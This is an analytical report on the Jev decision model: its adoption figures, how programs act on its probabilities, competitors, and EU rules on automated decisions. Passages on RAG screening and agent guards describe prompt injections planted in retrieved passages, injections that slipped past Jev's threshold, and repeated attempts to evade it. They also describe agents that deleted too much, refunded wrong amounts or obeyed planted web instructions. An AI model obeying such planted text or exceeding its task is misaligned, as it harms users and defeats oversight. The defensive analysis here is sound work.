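The best-documented figure comes from Vercel's September 18 post, *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*. Jev reached nearly 13% of paid teams in its first 24 hours on the gateway. It passed 10% within 18 hours, while no other recent launch reached 7% in a full day. Vercel says Jev reached twice as many teams as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and over six times as many as Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

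Vercel claims that Jev was adopted faster than any other model in its gateway's history, although the caption to its chart mentions only recent launches. In *TypeSafe Jev*, Constantin (2026) calls Jev the fastest-adopted model on Vercel "this year" in the headline, but the fastest in the gateway's history just below it. Constantin also counts the 24 hours from Jev's launch, whereas Vercel counted them from Jev's arrival on the gateway, which may have been a day or two later.

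A "paid team" pays Vercel for something, but not necessarily for Jev. Vercel doesn't say how many paid teams it has or how many requests a team had to send to be included, so one request from one programmer may have been enough. Shao writes that these teams "had tried" Jev, which is a safer claim than Vercel's suggestion that the launch shows how fast a specialised model can be adopted in production, because few companies would test a new kind of model and put it into a live product within a day.

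Trying a model through a gateway is also unusually easy, because the developer already has an account and a way to pay. If TypeSafe was still limiting its own sign-ups then, Vercel's customers could use Jev without waiting, which would have raised the figure. Vercel earns money when developers use its gateway, so it isn't neutral, but it also sells access to Jev's competitors and compared them all on the same measure. The figure is therefore good evidence that Jev attracted exceptional interest among developers who use Vercel, who are probably quicker to try new tools than most developers.

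Jev also drew early interest on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Botmonster Tech counted more than 3,000 repositories (project folders) exploring Jev in the first five days. Creating a repository takes more effort than signing up, but it may contain only a brief experiment.

### A million users and trillions of tokens

潘 reports that Jev passed a million users within days. The figure presumably comes from TypeSafe, since nobody else could count users across the whole service. The company hasn't explained whether a user is someone who registered, sent at least one request, or came back. It's also unclear whether the million includes people who used Jev only through Vercel.

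The claim about tokens is more informative about actual use. In October, TypeSafe said Jev was processing trillions of tokens a day. If all million users each sent 1,000 requests of 434 tokens, the size of the request about the coding agent's command, they would use 434 billion tokens in total, less than half of one day's traffic at one trillion. If TypeSafe's figure is right, casual trials can't account for it, and some users must be sending Jev very large amounts of material.

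They may not be paying for all of it, though. If each of a million users received $5 of credit, together they could process about 119 trillion tokens for free, enough for three trillion a day for more than a month. Most people probably never use up their credit, but the token count doesn't separate free use from paid use. Even at full price, a trillion input tokens brings in only $42,000.

The token count also doesn't show how many decisions Jev makes. A trillion tokens could be 2.3 billion requests of 434 tokens, or 31 million requests that each fill the standard context window. A few customers could also account for most of the traffic, particularly if they are working through backlogs. A company that sends Jev ten years of support messages in one week uses many tokens that week, then perhaps very few afterwards.

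### A third of the Fortune 500, or a quarter

On October 9, TypeSafe AI wrote that a third of the Fortune 500 (the 500 largest American companies by revenue) "are getting their Jev on", which would be about 167 companies. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the funding round, gave a figure of 25%, or 125 companies, on the same day. Neither company has publicly explained the difference.

The investor may have used an older count. Investors usually collect figures while they negotiate, and a company that gained a million users in days could plausibly go from 125 large companies to 167 in a week or two. Loose rounding is possible but less convincing. If the true number were 145, or 29%, both "a third" and "25%" would be careless roundings.

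Or the two could have counted different things. An engineer at a large bank might register with a work email address, spend ten cents of the free credit and never return. A team at another company might pay for Jev with a company card and test it for a month. A third company might send every support message through Jev and have software act on the answers. A list of email domains would include all three companies. A list of paying customers would leave out the first, and a list of systems in production would include only the third.

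Sign-ups alone could easily produce figures like these. Suppose every company on the list has 400 developers, and each developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying Jev. The share of companies with at least one user is then:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

If seven in ten of those who try Jev go on to pay, the chance that any one developer is a paying user falls to 0.0007, and about 24% of companies have at least one. These inputs are invented, but they show that "a third" and "a quarter" could both be true even if, in nearly every company, no more than one or two people had ever used Jev.

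TypeSafe's slang doesn't commit it to any of these definitions. 潘 restates the phrase more strongly, reporting that about a third of the Fortune 500 have adopted Jev. TypeSafe declined to name any of the companies. Its announcement also promises businesses "all the enterprise features you've been asking us for". Large companies often won't run important systems on a service without the controls they require, so some of the companies TypeSafe counts were probably interested but not yet ready to depend on Jev.

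### Profit and savings

TypeSafe also says it makes a profit after operating costs, though it doesn't disclose its revenue. A profit less than a month after launch would be unusual, and it would be some evidence against the suspicion that Jev's price is subsidised. But "operating costs" could mean only the servers that process requests, or it could include salaries, research and the training of new models. With a staff of about 20, TypeSafe could be profitable even under the broader definition. That definition would still leave out the two years of development before Jev earned anything, and a profit over a few weeks may not last once the company starts hiring and buying more computing power, as it plans to.

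In the October 9 announcement, TypeSafe says it has already saved customers "millions of dollars in production", but it doesn't name the customers, give an exact amount or say what they would have paid otherwise. The number of decisions needed to save that much depends heavily on which model Jev is compared with. At Benchmark Heaven's prices, Jev saves about 20 cents per 1,000 decisions compared with GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, so saving $2 million would take about 10 billion decisions. Compared with an LLM that costs $17.80 per 1,000 decisions, the most expensive case in TypeSafe's marketing, it would take about 113 million.

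Neither number is implausible. Ten billion decisions of 950 tokens each come to about 9.5 trillion tokens, a few days of the traffic TypeSafe claims. But many of those decisions may not have replaced an existing cost. For example, human reviewers would never have got to paddo's backlog of product matches, so Jev only added a small cost there. A company could still report a large saving on the same job by counting the wages it would have paid reviewers to check the matches. A proper estimate would also subtract the cost of adding Jev to existing software and of any wrong decisions it made.

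### Customers with names

A few users are publicly known. AI Engineer names Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace that has Jev score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the best 2,000 to a second model. This sounds like real, repeated use, but it is tiny compared with TypeSafe's token figure. If a candidate's profile takes 1,000 tokens, scoring all 6,000 uses 6 million tokens and costs about 25 cents.

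Vercel is a customer as well as a distributor. Huxiu's *刷屏全球的AI 新顶流Jev，一句话都不说，到底怎么玩？* (2026) reports that Vercel replaced an OpenAI classifier with Jev and found it more accurate and 5 to 18 times faster. This is a more useful endorsement than a sign-up because Vercel could compare Jev with a system it already used.

The largest company named is Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments. Simplify's *TypeSafe AI*, a company profile on a jobs site, says Workday has integrated Jev to choose, in under half a second, which components appear on a user's screen. The profile is a second-hand summary and doesn't make clear whether Workday's customers can use the feature yet. Even counting Workday, only three of the claimed 167 customers are named. Large companies often forbid suppliers to name them, so the missing names aren't evidence that the other customers don't exist,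 but without those names nobody can check what they do with Jev.

Some of the complaints suggest that people were trying to do serious work with Jev. In its mid-October post on Jev 1.14, TypeSafe acknowledged requests for a longer context window. It promised better stability and more features for "real deployment", and said it would publish a policy on retiring old versions. Such a policy matters mainly to businesses using Jev in live products.

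### Whether the trials lasted

Vercel wrote in September that the next test was whether the early adoption would last. The only later figure for Jev on Vercel's gateway comes from a TechCrunch article of October 16, as summarised in SnipVote's *Jev is Vercel’s fastest-adopted AI model ever* (2026). SnipVote publishes pairs of AI-written news summaries, and both summaries of the article say that Jev reached 35% of Vercel's paid teams within two weeks, nearly twice the share of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5.

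So interest continued after the first day. But a figure for teams "reached" is probably cumulative, meaning it counts every team that has ever used Jev and can never fall. If 13% of teams tried Jev on the first day, another 1.7% tried it on each of the next 13 days, and none of them ever came back, the total would still reach 35%, with only 1.7% of teams using Jev on the last day. The real pattern is unlikely to be that bad, but it would also fit the 35% figure.

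In *The rise and fall of Jev hype*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that excitement about Jev faded almost as fast as it had grown. He accepts that some companies use Jev but believes that open models cover most of its uses. He attributes the decline to people trying Jev and discovering its limits, but calls this speculation. He gives no usage data, and public attention is a poor measure of usage because developers who are happy with a model they have added to their software have little reason to keep posting about it.

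Data on AI models in general also give reason to doubt that early users will stay. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel data from November that put the half-life of AI models at six weeks. If that means a typical model's traffic halves every six weeks, one launched at the same time as Jev would have little more than a quarter of its original traffic by early December, almost twelve weeks later.

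Jev may not be typical, because replacing it can take more work. A team switching chat models often only has to change a name in its settings, but a team that has set thresholds on Jev's probabilities has to retest them with any replacement. Teams that never set thresholds don't have that extra work. The useful figure would be the share of September's first-day teams that were still sending regular requests in November. Vercel should be able to calculate it from its gateway records, but no such figure for Jev appears to be public.

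## How programs act on Jev's answers, and where that goes wrong

TypeSafe's documentation describes four ways for a program to use Jev. The program can act on its own when Jev's confidence is above a threshold (confidence-gated routing), ask many questions in one request (speculative fan-out), add up separate scores (composite scoring), or pass a request to the part of the system that suits it (intent routing). In each pattern, Jev supplies a judgement and ordinary code decides how to act on it. In an example from TypeSafe's Allie Laabs, reported by AI Engineer, Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. If Jev mistakes a complaint about a three-year-old order for a refund request, the code can still stop the payment, but it can't catch the same mistake when the customer is eligible for a refund and only wanted a replacement.

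### Setting a threshold

Suppose a wrong automatic action costs $20 and a human check costs $0.50. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × $20 on average. The program should therefore act alone only when:

(1 − *p*) × 20 < 0.50, or *p* > 0.975

If an error costs *E* and a check costs *C*, the threshold for acting without a check is 1 − *C*/*E*. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the payout complaint was about billing. Acting on that answer has an expected cost of $0.60, so a person should check the message first. If an error costs $10, the expected cost is $0.30 and the program should go ahead.

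This assumes reviewers are always right. If they get 2% of messages wrong, each check costs an average of $0.50 + 0.02 × $20 = $0.90. The threshold for a $20 error then falls to 0.955, so the payout complaint no longer needs a check.

The formula also assumes that Jev's 0.97 is accurate. For 10,000 answers at 0.97, the cost of acting on all of them depends on how many are really right:

| Share actually right | Wrong answers | Cost at $10 per error | Cost at $20 per error |
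|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 97% | 300 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Checking all 10,000 answers would cost $5,000. If each error costs $10, the program acts alone, at an expected cost of $3,000. But if only 90% of the answers are right, the errors cost $10,000, twice the cost of checking everything. Underconfidence wastes money too. If each error costs $20, the program sends every answer to a person, which costs $5,000. If 99% of the answers were right, acting alone would have cost only $2,000.

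Islam found that Jev gave 41% of its answers on banking messages a confidence of 1.0, and that 97.5% of those answers were right. A program that took the 1.0 literally would calculate an error rate of zero instead of 2.5%. If each error costs $20, a 2.5% error rate costs an average of $0.50 per answer, the same as having a person check it.

Islam therefore recommends that a company choose the threshold by measuring accuracy on its own labelled messages. With a target of 95% accuracy among automated answers, about 58% to 60% of the test messages could be handled without a person. But that target is an average, and the cost rule applies to each message. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were 97.5% right, so the less confident automated answers must have been right only about 89% of the time. At $8 per error, the automated group as a whole looks worth automating because its expected cost is $0.40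 per message. The less confident answers in it cost about $0.85 each, so people should check those.

In *Jev by TypeSafe AI in Workflow Orchestration and Process Intelligence*, Waehner (2026) adds a middle confidence band. The program acts on high-confidence answers, sends medium ones to an LLM and low ones to a person, and logs every decision. The LLM helps only if it tends to be right where Jev is wrong. If both models misread the same messages, consulting the LLM mostly adds delay.

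People see only the doubtful messages, so a company can't find confident mistakes from the log alone. It could have someone check a random 200 of the 10,000 automatic answers, which would cost $100. About six of the 200 will be wrong if the answers at 0.97 are 97% right, and about 20 if they are 90% right, which is a large enough difference to notice.

### Many questions in one request

Because extra questions barely slow Jev down, a program can start by asking every question it might need answered, then ignore the answers it doesn't use. TypeSafe AI's *Classifying RAG passages* applies this to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds passages and an LLM writes an answer from them. The search looks for text that resembles the query, so it can return passages that are irrelevant, contradict the query's assumptions or contain instructions aimed at the LLM.

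For each query, the search keeps 12 passages and the program sends Jev a separate request about each one. Every request has the same four nouls, and the program compares the answers with thresholds set in its code:

| Question about the passage | Threshold | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Does it try to instruct the model? | above 0.70 | keeps it out of the prompt |
| Does it contradict something the query assumes? | above 0.70 | presents it separately, as conflicting information |
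| Is it relevant? | below 0.45 | treats it as unrelated to the query |
| Does it state something usable in an answer? | above 0.55 | treats it as evidence |

Each query requires 48 judgements before the LLM writes anything. TypeSafe's demonstration used 80 passages of real documentation about user logins and one planted passage, which reads like a normal forum answer until its last paragraph. Two of the six queries contained false assumptions. The demonstration shows how the method works, but it has too few cases to establish how often the method fails.

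The 0.70 limit for planted instructions may well be too high. When Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on prompt injections, it gave half of them a probability below 0.5, so a limit of 0.70 would have let at least half through. Jev ranked nearly all the attacks above the harmless texts, which suggests a much lower limit would catch more of them without many false alarms. TypeSafe's demonstration used an earlier version of Jev and its own wording, so a developer would have to run tests to find the right limit.

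### Combined scores and routing by intent

Composite scoring, as in TypeSafe AI's start-up pitch example, lets a strength make up for a weakness, which isn't always sensible. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 4 and the weights are equal. An idea that nobody can build but that has a huge market might get 4 for market size, 0 for feasibility and 4 for difference from rivals. Its average of 2.67 would beat that of a sound, modest idea that got 2.5 on everything. If feasibility is essential, the code needs a separate minimum for it.

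Intent routing works well when a request has one clear purpose. In a recorded example from Jevals, a restaurant guest asks to move a reservation from Friday to Saturday night. Jev gives 1.00 to "change" and 0.00 to booking, cancelling and asking a question.

In *Routing with Jev, Laya and LangChain4j Agentic, part 2*, Dubois (2026) describes a harder case, a car-rental assistant made up of several specialist agents. The program used one choice question to ask Jev which agent should handle the request, then called the agent Jev chose. It also used a noul to check each reply. Clear requests reached the right agent on the first try with the real API, but ambiguous ones still went to only one agent. Dubois changed the questions and added a step that lets the program call several agents.

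A choice question causes problems when two answers can be correct. If a customer's message asks to cancel one booking and reports damage from another, Jev may give each specialist a probability of 0.5. It could return the same numbers for a vague message that belongs to only one of them. With a separate noul for each specialist, the first message can get a high probability for both.

### Checking an agent's commands

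In *The AI-Native If Statement*, Larson (2026) reports seeing agents fail mostly through what they did rather than what they wrote. They refunded the wrong amount, deleted more than they were asked to, or followed instructions planted in web pages. Larson built a guard over a weekend that checks each action before the agent takes it. Fixed rules set the minimum level of protection, and the guard uses Jev's confidence for cases that need judgement.

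For example, when the coding agent proposed overwriting the project's main branch, Jev gave 0.50 to asking a person and 0.49 to blocking the command. In the same request, it gave a probability of 0.23 that the task needed the command and 0.91 that the command could overwrite work other people rely on.

The near tie between asking and blocking makes the answer look more doubtful than it is. Both stop the command, and together they got 0.99, leaving about 0.01 for running it. The program should first decide whether running the command is safe enough, and choose between asking and blocking only if it isn't. A badly written program might see that no option passed 0.9 and fall back to its default, which would be disastrous if the default is to run the command.

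The separate answers lean towards blocking the command rather than asking a person about it, since the command is probably unnecessary and could do damage. But when the two options are this close, asking is a reasonable default because one brief question would settle the matter. If running and blocking were nearly tied instead, the program should still ask a person, even if Jev ranked asking last.

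For actions this harmful, a threshold on Jev's probability is hard to justify. If overwriting colleagues' work costs $1,000 and asking costs $0.50, the program should run the command without asking only if the chance of harm is below 0.0005. As a rule of thumb, *n* test cases without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To confirm a rate below 0.0005, the company would need about 6,000 labelled cases without an error. Blocking forced overwrites of the main branch is much simpler, and common code-hosting services let users do this.

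Karo and ToxSec (2026), in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, make the same distinction. They see Jev as a cheap sensor for suspicious actions and warn against using it to grant permission. A programming lesson from Vercel, which isn't about Jev, has students temporarily let any classification above 0.95 skip human approval. A public interface change that should need approval then goes through without it, because the model is confident about what kind of change it is. The lesson concludes that confidence "grants no authority". A model can be 99% sure that a customer wants a $5,000 refund, but that isn't a reason to pay it.

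Jev's speed matters because an agent may take hundreds of steps. If the program checks every step, the developer doesn't have to guess in advance which ones will be dangerous. The check on the overwrite took 0.42 seconds and cost $0.00002. At that rate, checking a 200-step task would add 84 seconds and less than half a cent. GPT-6 Luna at its highest setting took 11.34 seconds per answer, which would add 38 minutes. A small LLM that answers in a second or two would add three to seven minutes, which is tolerable for many tasks.

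Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 steps are dangerous, and the guard catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless steps. Reviewers then get 1,089 alerts, of which only about 8% are real, and may start approving everything out of habit. Fixed rules can reduce the number of alerts by letting through actions that can't do harm, such as reading a file in the project folder.

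### Misleading input and repeated mistakes

The text Jev judges often comes from someone who cares about the result. If customers learn that mentioning a deadline gets them a faster reply, more of them will mention deadlines. Even if those deadlines are real, the urgency score becomes less useful.

Deliberate attacks are more serious. Karo and ToxSec point out that attackers have every reason to manipulate the text Jev is given, and the missed prompt injections show that its answers can be wrong on such text. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If Jev catches 90% of attempts and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one attempt past it. A cap on refunds or a block on certain commands limits the damage when an attempt succeeds.

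*TypedBench* found that rewording a rule without changing its meaning can considerably alter a decision model's accuracy. A developer who rewords a question to improve it should therefore test the threshold again, even if the new wording looks equivalent.

A consistent mistake does more harm when a program makes thousands of decisions. Ten support workers will probably misread different messages, and one may notice another's error. If Jev misreads a certain kind of payout complaint, it is likely to misread most of them, at every company that asks the same question. These mistakes can also build up before anyone has time to check. Jev went through paddo's backlog of product matches in 13 minutes, less time than a person would need to inspect a decent sample. A cautious company would run a few hundred cases first, have someone read them, and make sure it can undo the program's actions.

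### Decisions about people

In the launch post, Almeida says Jev "gives up string generation", so it can't write a reason for its answers. The lack of a reason matters a lot to someone who has lost a job opportunity or a loan, but hardly at all when a support message is misrouted, because another team can forward it.

Asking separate questions partly explains a decision. A recruiter could tell a candidate that Jev gave them 3.1 out of 4 for relevant experience but 0.8 for industry knowledge, and that the second score kept their total below the cutoff. The recruiter still can't say why Jev gave 0.8. An LLM asked to explain the score would give a plausible reason, but it has no access to what happened inside Jev.

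Changing the input and asking again is more informative. Jack & Jill, the recruitment marketplace, could rescore all the candidates for a role without their names or schools for about another 25 cents, and see who crosses the cutoff. This can reveal that those details affect the result, although the rest of a profile may still hint at them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's introductory text gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human involvement. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies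 on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Putting a person at the end of the process doesn't always avoid this rule. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can count as the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who automatically rejects everyone below Jev's cutoff could hardly argue that Jev only gave advice. To avoid the rule, someone with the authority and time to disagree has to consider each case.

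The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. A complex formula isn't enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that uses Jev could work that out by repeating the request with different data, so it may be able to comply even though Jev gives no written reasons. But to reproduce the decision, the company has to keep the original state, questions, thresholds and model version.

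The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for high-risk systems, including those that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. It requires human oversight and gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for such systems until as late as December 2027. The delay would not affect the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

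## September 29 to December 2026: competing decision models

On September 29, two weeks after Jev's launch, OpenAI announced a competing service, the Decisions API, at its developer day. It takes context and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns an answer with a probability. *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (杨, 2026) reports that the API responds in about 150 milliseconds, roughly ten times faster than OpenAI's small model Luna does through the company's ordinary interface. OpenAI opened a public beta on October 6, three days before TypeSafe announced its funding round, and made the service generally available on October 22.

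Nikunj Handa, who runs OpenAI's API products, credits Jev with the idea. 智东西 reports that his team saw Jev and realised how many uses such a model could have. They took GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released on September 22, and changed how it runs, without training a new model. This cut the response time on some tasks from between one and three seconds to between 100 and 180 milliseconds. Handa said OpenAI might later train a model specially for these tasks.

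### What OpenAI offers

The three answer types match Jev's, except that OpenAI calls a noul a "predicate". The programmer Simon Willison already had a plugin that connected his own software to Jev, so he had GPT-6 Astra read OpenAI's documentation and write a similar one. Willison (2026), in *Release*, calls the two interfaces very similar. In his example, he asked whether a photo of two pelicans contains any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. Jev's public version accepted only text that day, but TypeSafe made image input available about a week later.

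OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a limit of 400 questions per request, up from 200 in the beta. Developers can also send JSON directly and put images in a question's instructions (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026).

OpenAI's service costs $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, compared with $0.042 for Jev at launch. At 950 tokens per decision, the average in Benchmark Heaven's tests, ten million decisions would cost $950 with OpenAI and about $400 with Jev, and most companies making that many decisions would not choose a supplier based on a $550 difference.

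OpenAI charges only $0.01 per million tokens for cached input, which is material that it has recently processed and stored. If a share *c* of the input comes from the cache, OpenAI undercuts Jev's launch price when:

0.10 × (1 − *c*) + 0.01 × *c* < 0.042, or *c* > 0.64

This leaves out any charge for storing the material. A support desk that sends the same long refund policy with every message could easily pass 64%.

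OpenAI also charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Luna through its ordinary interface, plus $0.50 per million output tokens. The Decisions API therefore saves money only on output. Ramp, which makes finance software for businesses, reports that it pays 30% less than it did with Luna. If it sent the same input to both, output must have made up 30% of the old bill, or about 86 output tokens for every 1,000 input tokens. A company whose prompts already made Luna answer in one word would save almost nothing.

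Luna's price also made part of TypeSafe's launch pitch outdated within a week. Almeida had said that even the cheapest LLMs cost about five times as much as Jev for input, but Luna costs only 2.4 times as much.

*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) gives results from five early users:

| Company | Use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Box | sorting business documents and choosing the next step | about 5 times faster on 30 insurance certificates, with the same accuracy |
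| Datadog | rating the risk of an agent's commands before they run | 40 times faster than frontier models, with comparable accuracy |
| Ramp | matching AI costs to the work that caused them | 4 times faster and 30% cheaper than GPT-6 Luna |
| Sierra | customer-service agents | about 3 times faster and 90% cheaper per call than its previous method |
| Speak | spoken language lessons | 0.13 seconds to the next action, down from 1.4 |

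OpenAI chose these examples, and none of them compares the service with Jev. Thirty certificates are too few to establish equal accuracy, because a method with an error rate 5 percentage points higher would make only one or two extra mistakes. Datadog's figure is the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish. This is a sensible measure for a safety check because a few very slow replies can delay a repair.

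Speak uses a feature OpenAI added on October 15 that connects the Decisions API to OpenAI's voice model, GPT-Live, so an app can act while the customer is still talking. OpenAI can sell the two together, which is harder for a company that makes only decision models. Handa also hopes to reach a response time of about 60 milliseconds, which he thinks would let developers check every frame of a video. At that speed, calls made one after another could check about 17 frames a second, so ordinary video, at 24 or more, would still need overlapping calls.

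### Stopping an LLM before it writes

OpenAI could turn Luna into a decision model without extra training because an LLM calculates probabilities before it writes anything. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) describes a simple method that works with open models, though OpenAI may use a more elaborate one. As in the tests by Deußer and colleagues, the software labels each option with a letter and looks up the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token. It then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, without having the model write any text.

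Suppose the four teams that could handle the payout complaint are A (billing), B (technical), C (account) and D (sales), and the model gives these letters probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01. The remaining 0.10 is on other tokens, such as "The", which would begin a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.90, gives 0.67 for billing, 0.28 for technical, 0.04 for account and 0.01 for sales. In practice, other tokens often get almost no probability. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, put 99.99% of its probability on the letters.

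Letters run out after 26 options, and the version by Geuter and colleagues reads only 16 at a time. *LLM-as-Jev* uses numbers in square brackets instead. Numbers cause a problem of their own, since a "1" could be option 1 or the start of option 12. The closing bracket settles it, because "1]" isn't the beginning of "12]". If the model reads digits separately, the probability of option 12 is the product of three steps:

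P("12]") = P("1") × P("2" after "1") × P("]" after "12")

The software has the full list of possible answers in advance, so it can score them in parallel. For 150 options, it needs to process the prompt once and take at most three short steps.

The raw probabilities have two common faults. The first is a preference for certain labels or positions, which *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) tries to correct. Suppose a model puts 0.7 on option A and 0.3 on option B when given a blank message, and 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B when given a real one. Dividing the second pair by the first and rescaling gives 0.39 for A and 0.61 for B, so the real message favours B. A developer can also ask several times with the options in different orders and average the results, but the model has to read more text for each extra order.

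The other fault is overconfidence. Geuter and colleagues corrected it in Gemma with temperature scaling and needed a temperature of 6 for choice questions. With two options, that changes a raw probability of 0.999 to 0.76. A developer who skipped the correction would let the program act alone on many answers that a person should check.

Reading probabilities also requires a model that makes them available. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which tests Jev on political science studies, notes that commercial services usually withhold token probabilities for reasoning models. OpenAI's changelog lists token probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support. Developers who want probabilities from a strong closed model therefore depend on its owner to offer something like the Decisions API.

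### Amazon trains its own

Amazon released Strands Decider 2B on October 1. *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (Nonato de Paula, 2026) presents it as a small open-source model for experiments and local development, and Webrazzi's *Amazon'dan Jev’e rakip açık kaynaklı karar modeli* (2026) reports that Jev inspired it. Anyone can download the weights. The model's roughly 2 billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on many laptops. A support desk that runs it locally sends no customer messages to another company and has no network delay.

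Amazon started from Qwen3.5-2B, an open Alibaba model, according to DoNews' *亚马逊开源Strands Decider 2B决策模型* (2026). The developers removed the part that produces next-token probabilities and replaced it with a small scoring head of about 1.04 million parameters, which scores the options directly. They adapted the rest of the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original table of weights *W* unchanged and trains a small correction to add to it:

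*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 16, which Amazon used, *B* has 2,048 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% as many, so training needs much less memory.

On an RTX 3090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, the model took a median of 153 milliseconds for small decisions. It came third on JevBench for accuracy and calibration among models of about its size. Jev isn't in that size class, so the ranking doesn't compare the model with Jev, which is the comparison that matters most to a potential Jev customer.

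On November 9, the same team published *Amazon saves millions by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Strands Decider* (Strands Agents, 2026). Two Amazon engineers had replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the decision model in what the Strands team calls one of the world's biggest internal ticketing systems. The ticketing team says labelling costs fell by 98%, according to *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2* (Faisal, 2026).

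This is good evidence that a free model can do the kind of work TypeSafe charges for, at very large scale. But Sonnet 4.6 is an older general-purpose LLM that costs far more than Jev or Luna, so switching to either of those would also have saved a lot of money. Amazon's engineers also had the Decider team in-house, which most businesses don't.

Strands Decider v2 followed on November 23, with five models based on Google's Gemma 4. The smallest can run on an ordinary processor, and the largest has 31 billion parameters. The models accept up to 255 options, and their Apache 2.0 licence allows companies to modify them and use them commercially. 杨 (2026), in *亚马逊发布 5 款决策模型，基于谷歌 Gemma 4 打造*, reports that Amazon used 17.5 million training examples, focused particularly on long inputs, and improved results on images and video. By Amazon's own figures, the 31-billion-parameter model averaged 82.1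 on six text benchmarks, compared with 70.0 for a 26-billion-parameter model from the first series.

### Microsoft, Cloudflare and dozens of smaller projects

By October 13, Microsoft had released Microsoft-Decision-1, a model for routing, classifying, prioritising and checking. In *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, Smith (2026) reports that it is available in Microsoft Foundry, the company's AI platform, and through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. He warns that speed is no use if the decisions are wrong, and advises buyers to look at calibration.

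TypeSafe released Jev 1.14.0 the next day, with the image features and longer context described earlier. It was still the version that Artificial Analysis tested in November. On October 23, more than two weeks after OpenAI's beta opened, 智东西 reported that TypeSafe still held a leading position in OpenRouter's usage ranking. That ranking covers only one gateway, so it excludes developers who use OpenAI's service directly.

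Cloudflare, which runs a global network that delivers and protects websites, released an open model called Clef. Geuter and colleagues list it among several fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, along with one from the AI search company Perplexity. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a model this size need about 54 gigabytes of memory, too much for most personal computers unless the developer compresses them.

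Individual programmers released competing models sooner than the large companies did. By September 28, less than two weeks after Jev's launch, JevBench listed more than 60 community models, according to *LLM-as-Jev*. Many have names like Kev, NanoJev and Open-Jev. Geuter and colleagues note that few of these projects publish results beyond the JevBench leaderboard, so a high rank there may partly reflect tuning for that test. Their own four Jeff 1.1 models are also free to download.

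The table compares Jev with OpenAI's service and some of the open models:

| Model or service | Weights | Inputs | Price | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | closed | text and JSON; images in the "danger zone" | $0.042 per million input tokens at launch | TypeSafe's service, or gateways such as Vercel's |
| Decisions API | closed | text, JSON and images | $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.01 if cached | OpenAI's service, with US and EU processing |
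| Strands Decider 2B | open | text | free, plus hardware | the user's processor or graphics card |
| Strands Decider v2 | open | text, images and video | free, plus hardware | the user's hardware; the smallest needs no graphics card |
| Clef | open | text and JSON | free, plus hardware | the user's hardware or a rented server |
| Jeff 1.1 | open | text and JSON | free, plus hardware | the user's hardware or a rented server |

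### Whether rivals can copy Jev

The best evidence that other models can come close to Jev comes from Geuter and colleagues. They wrote a test of 2,352 questions and scored each model out of 100 for accuracy and calibration combined. Jev scored 80.1, and Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 with no extra training, using only the answer letters and temperature scaling.

The researchers then trained Gemma with LoRA on 261,561 decisions, some from public datasets and others written by LLMs or by code, and its score rose to 89.0. They used no reinforcement learning and no new architecture. Training only a new scoring head on the unchanged model gave no improvement, while training the model with its original head worked as well as training both. Like the studies in Tang and Zheng's review, these results suggest that the typed format doesn't make a model more accurate.

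The trained Gemma's nine-point lead over Jev probably overstates its advantage. The researchers chose some training settings based on scores on their own test. Qwen3.8-27B also supplied many of the training answers and was one of three models that checked most of the test's answers. A model trained on its output may therefore gain points just by matching Qwen's judgments. On seven outside datasets that the researchers had not used for training, the trained Gemma averaged 88.2% and Jev 88.0%. Jev led by 92.9% to 89.5% on six tests that rely more on general knowledge, although Deußer and colleagues suspect that Jev's training data included one of them, MMLU. Overall, the results support rough equality with Jev more than a clear win.

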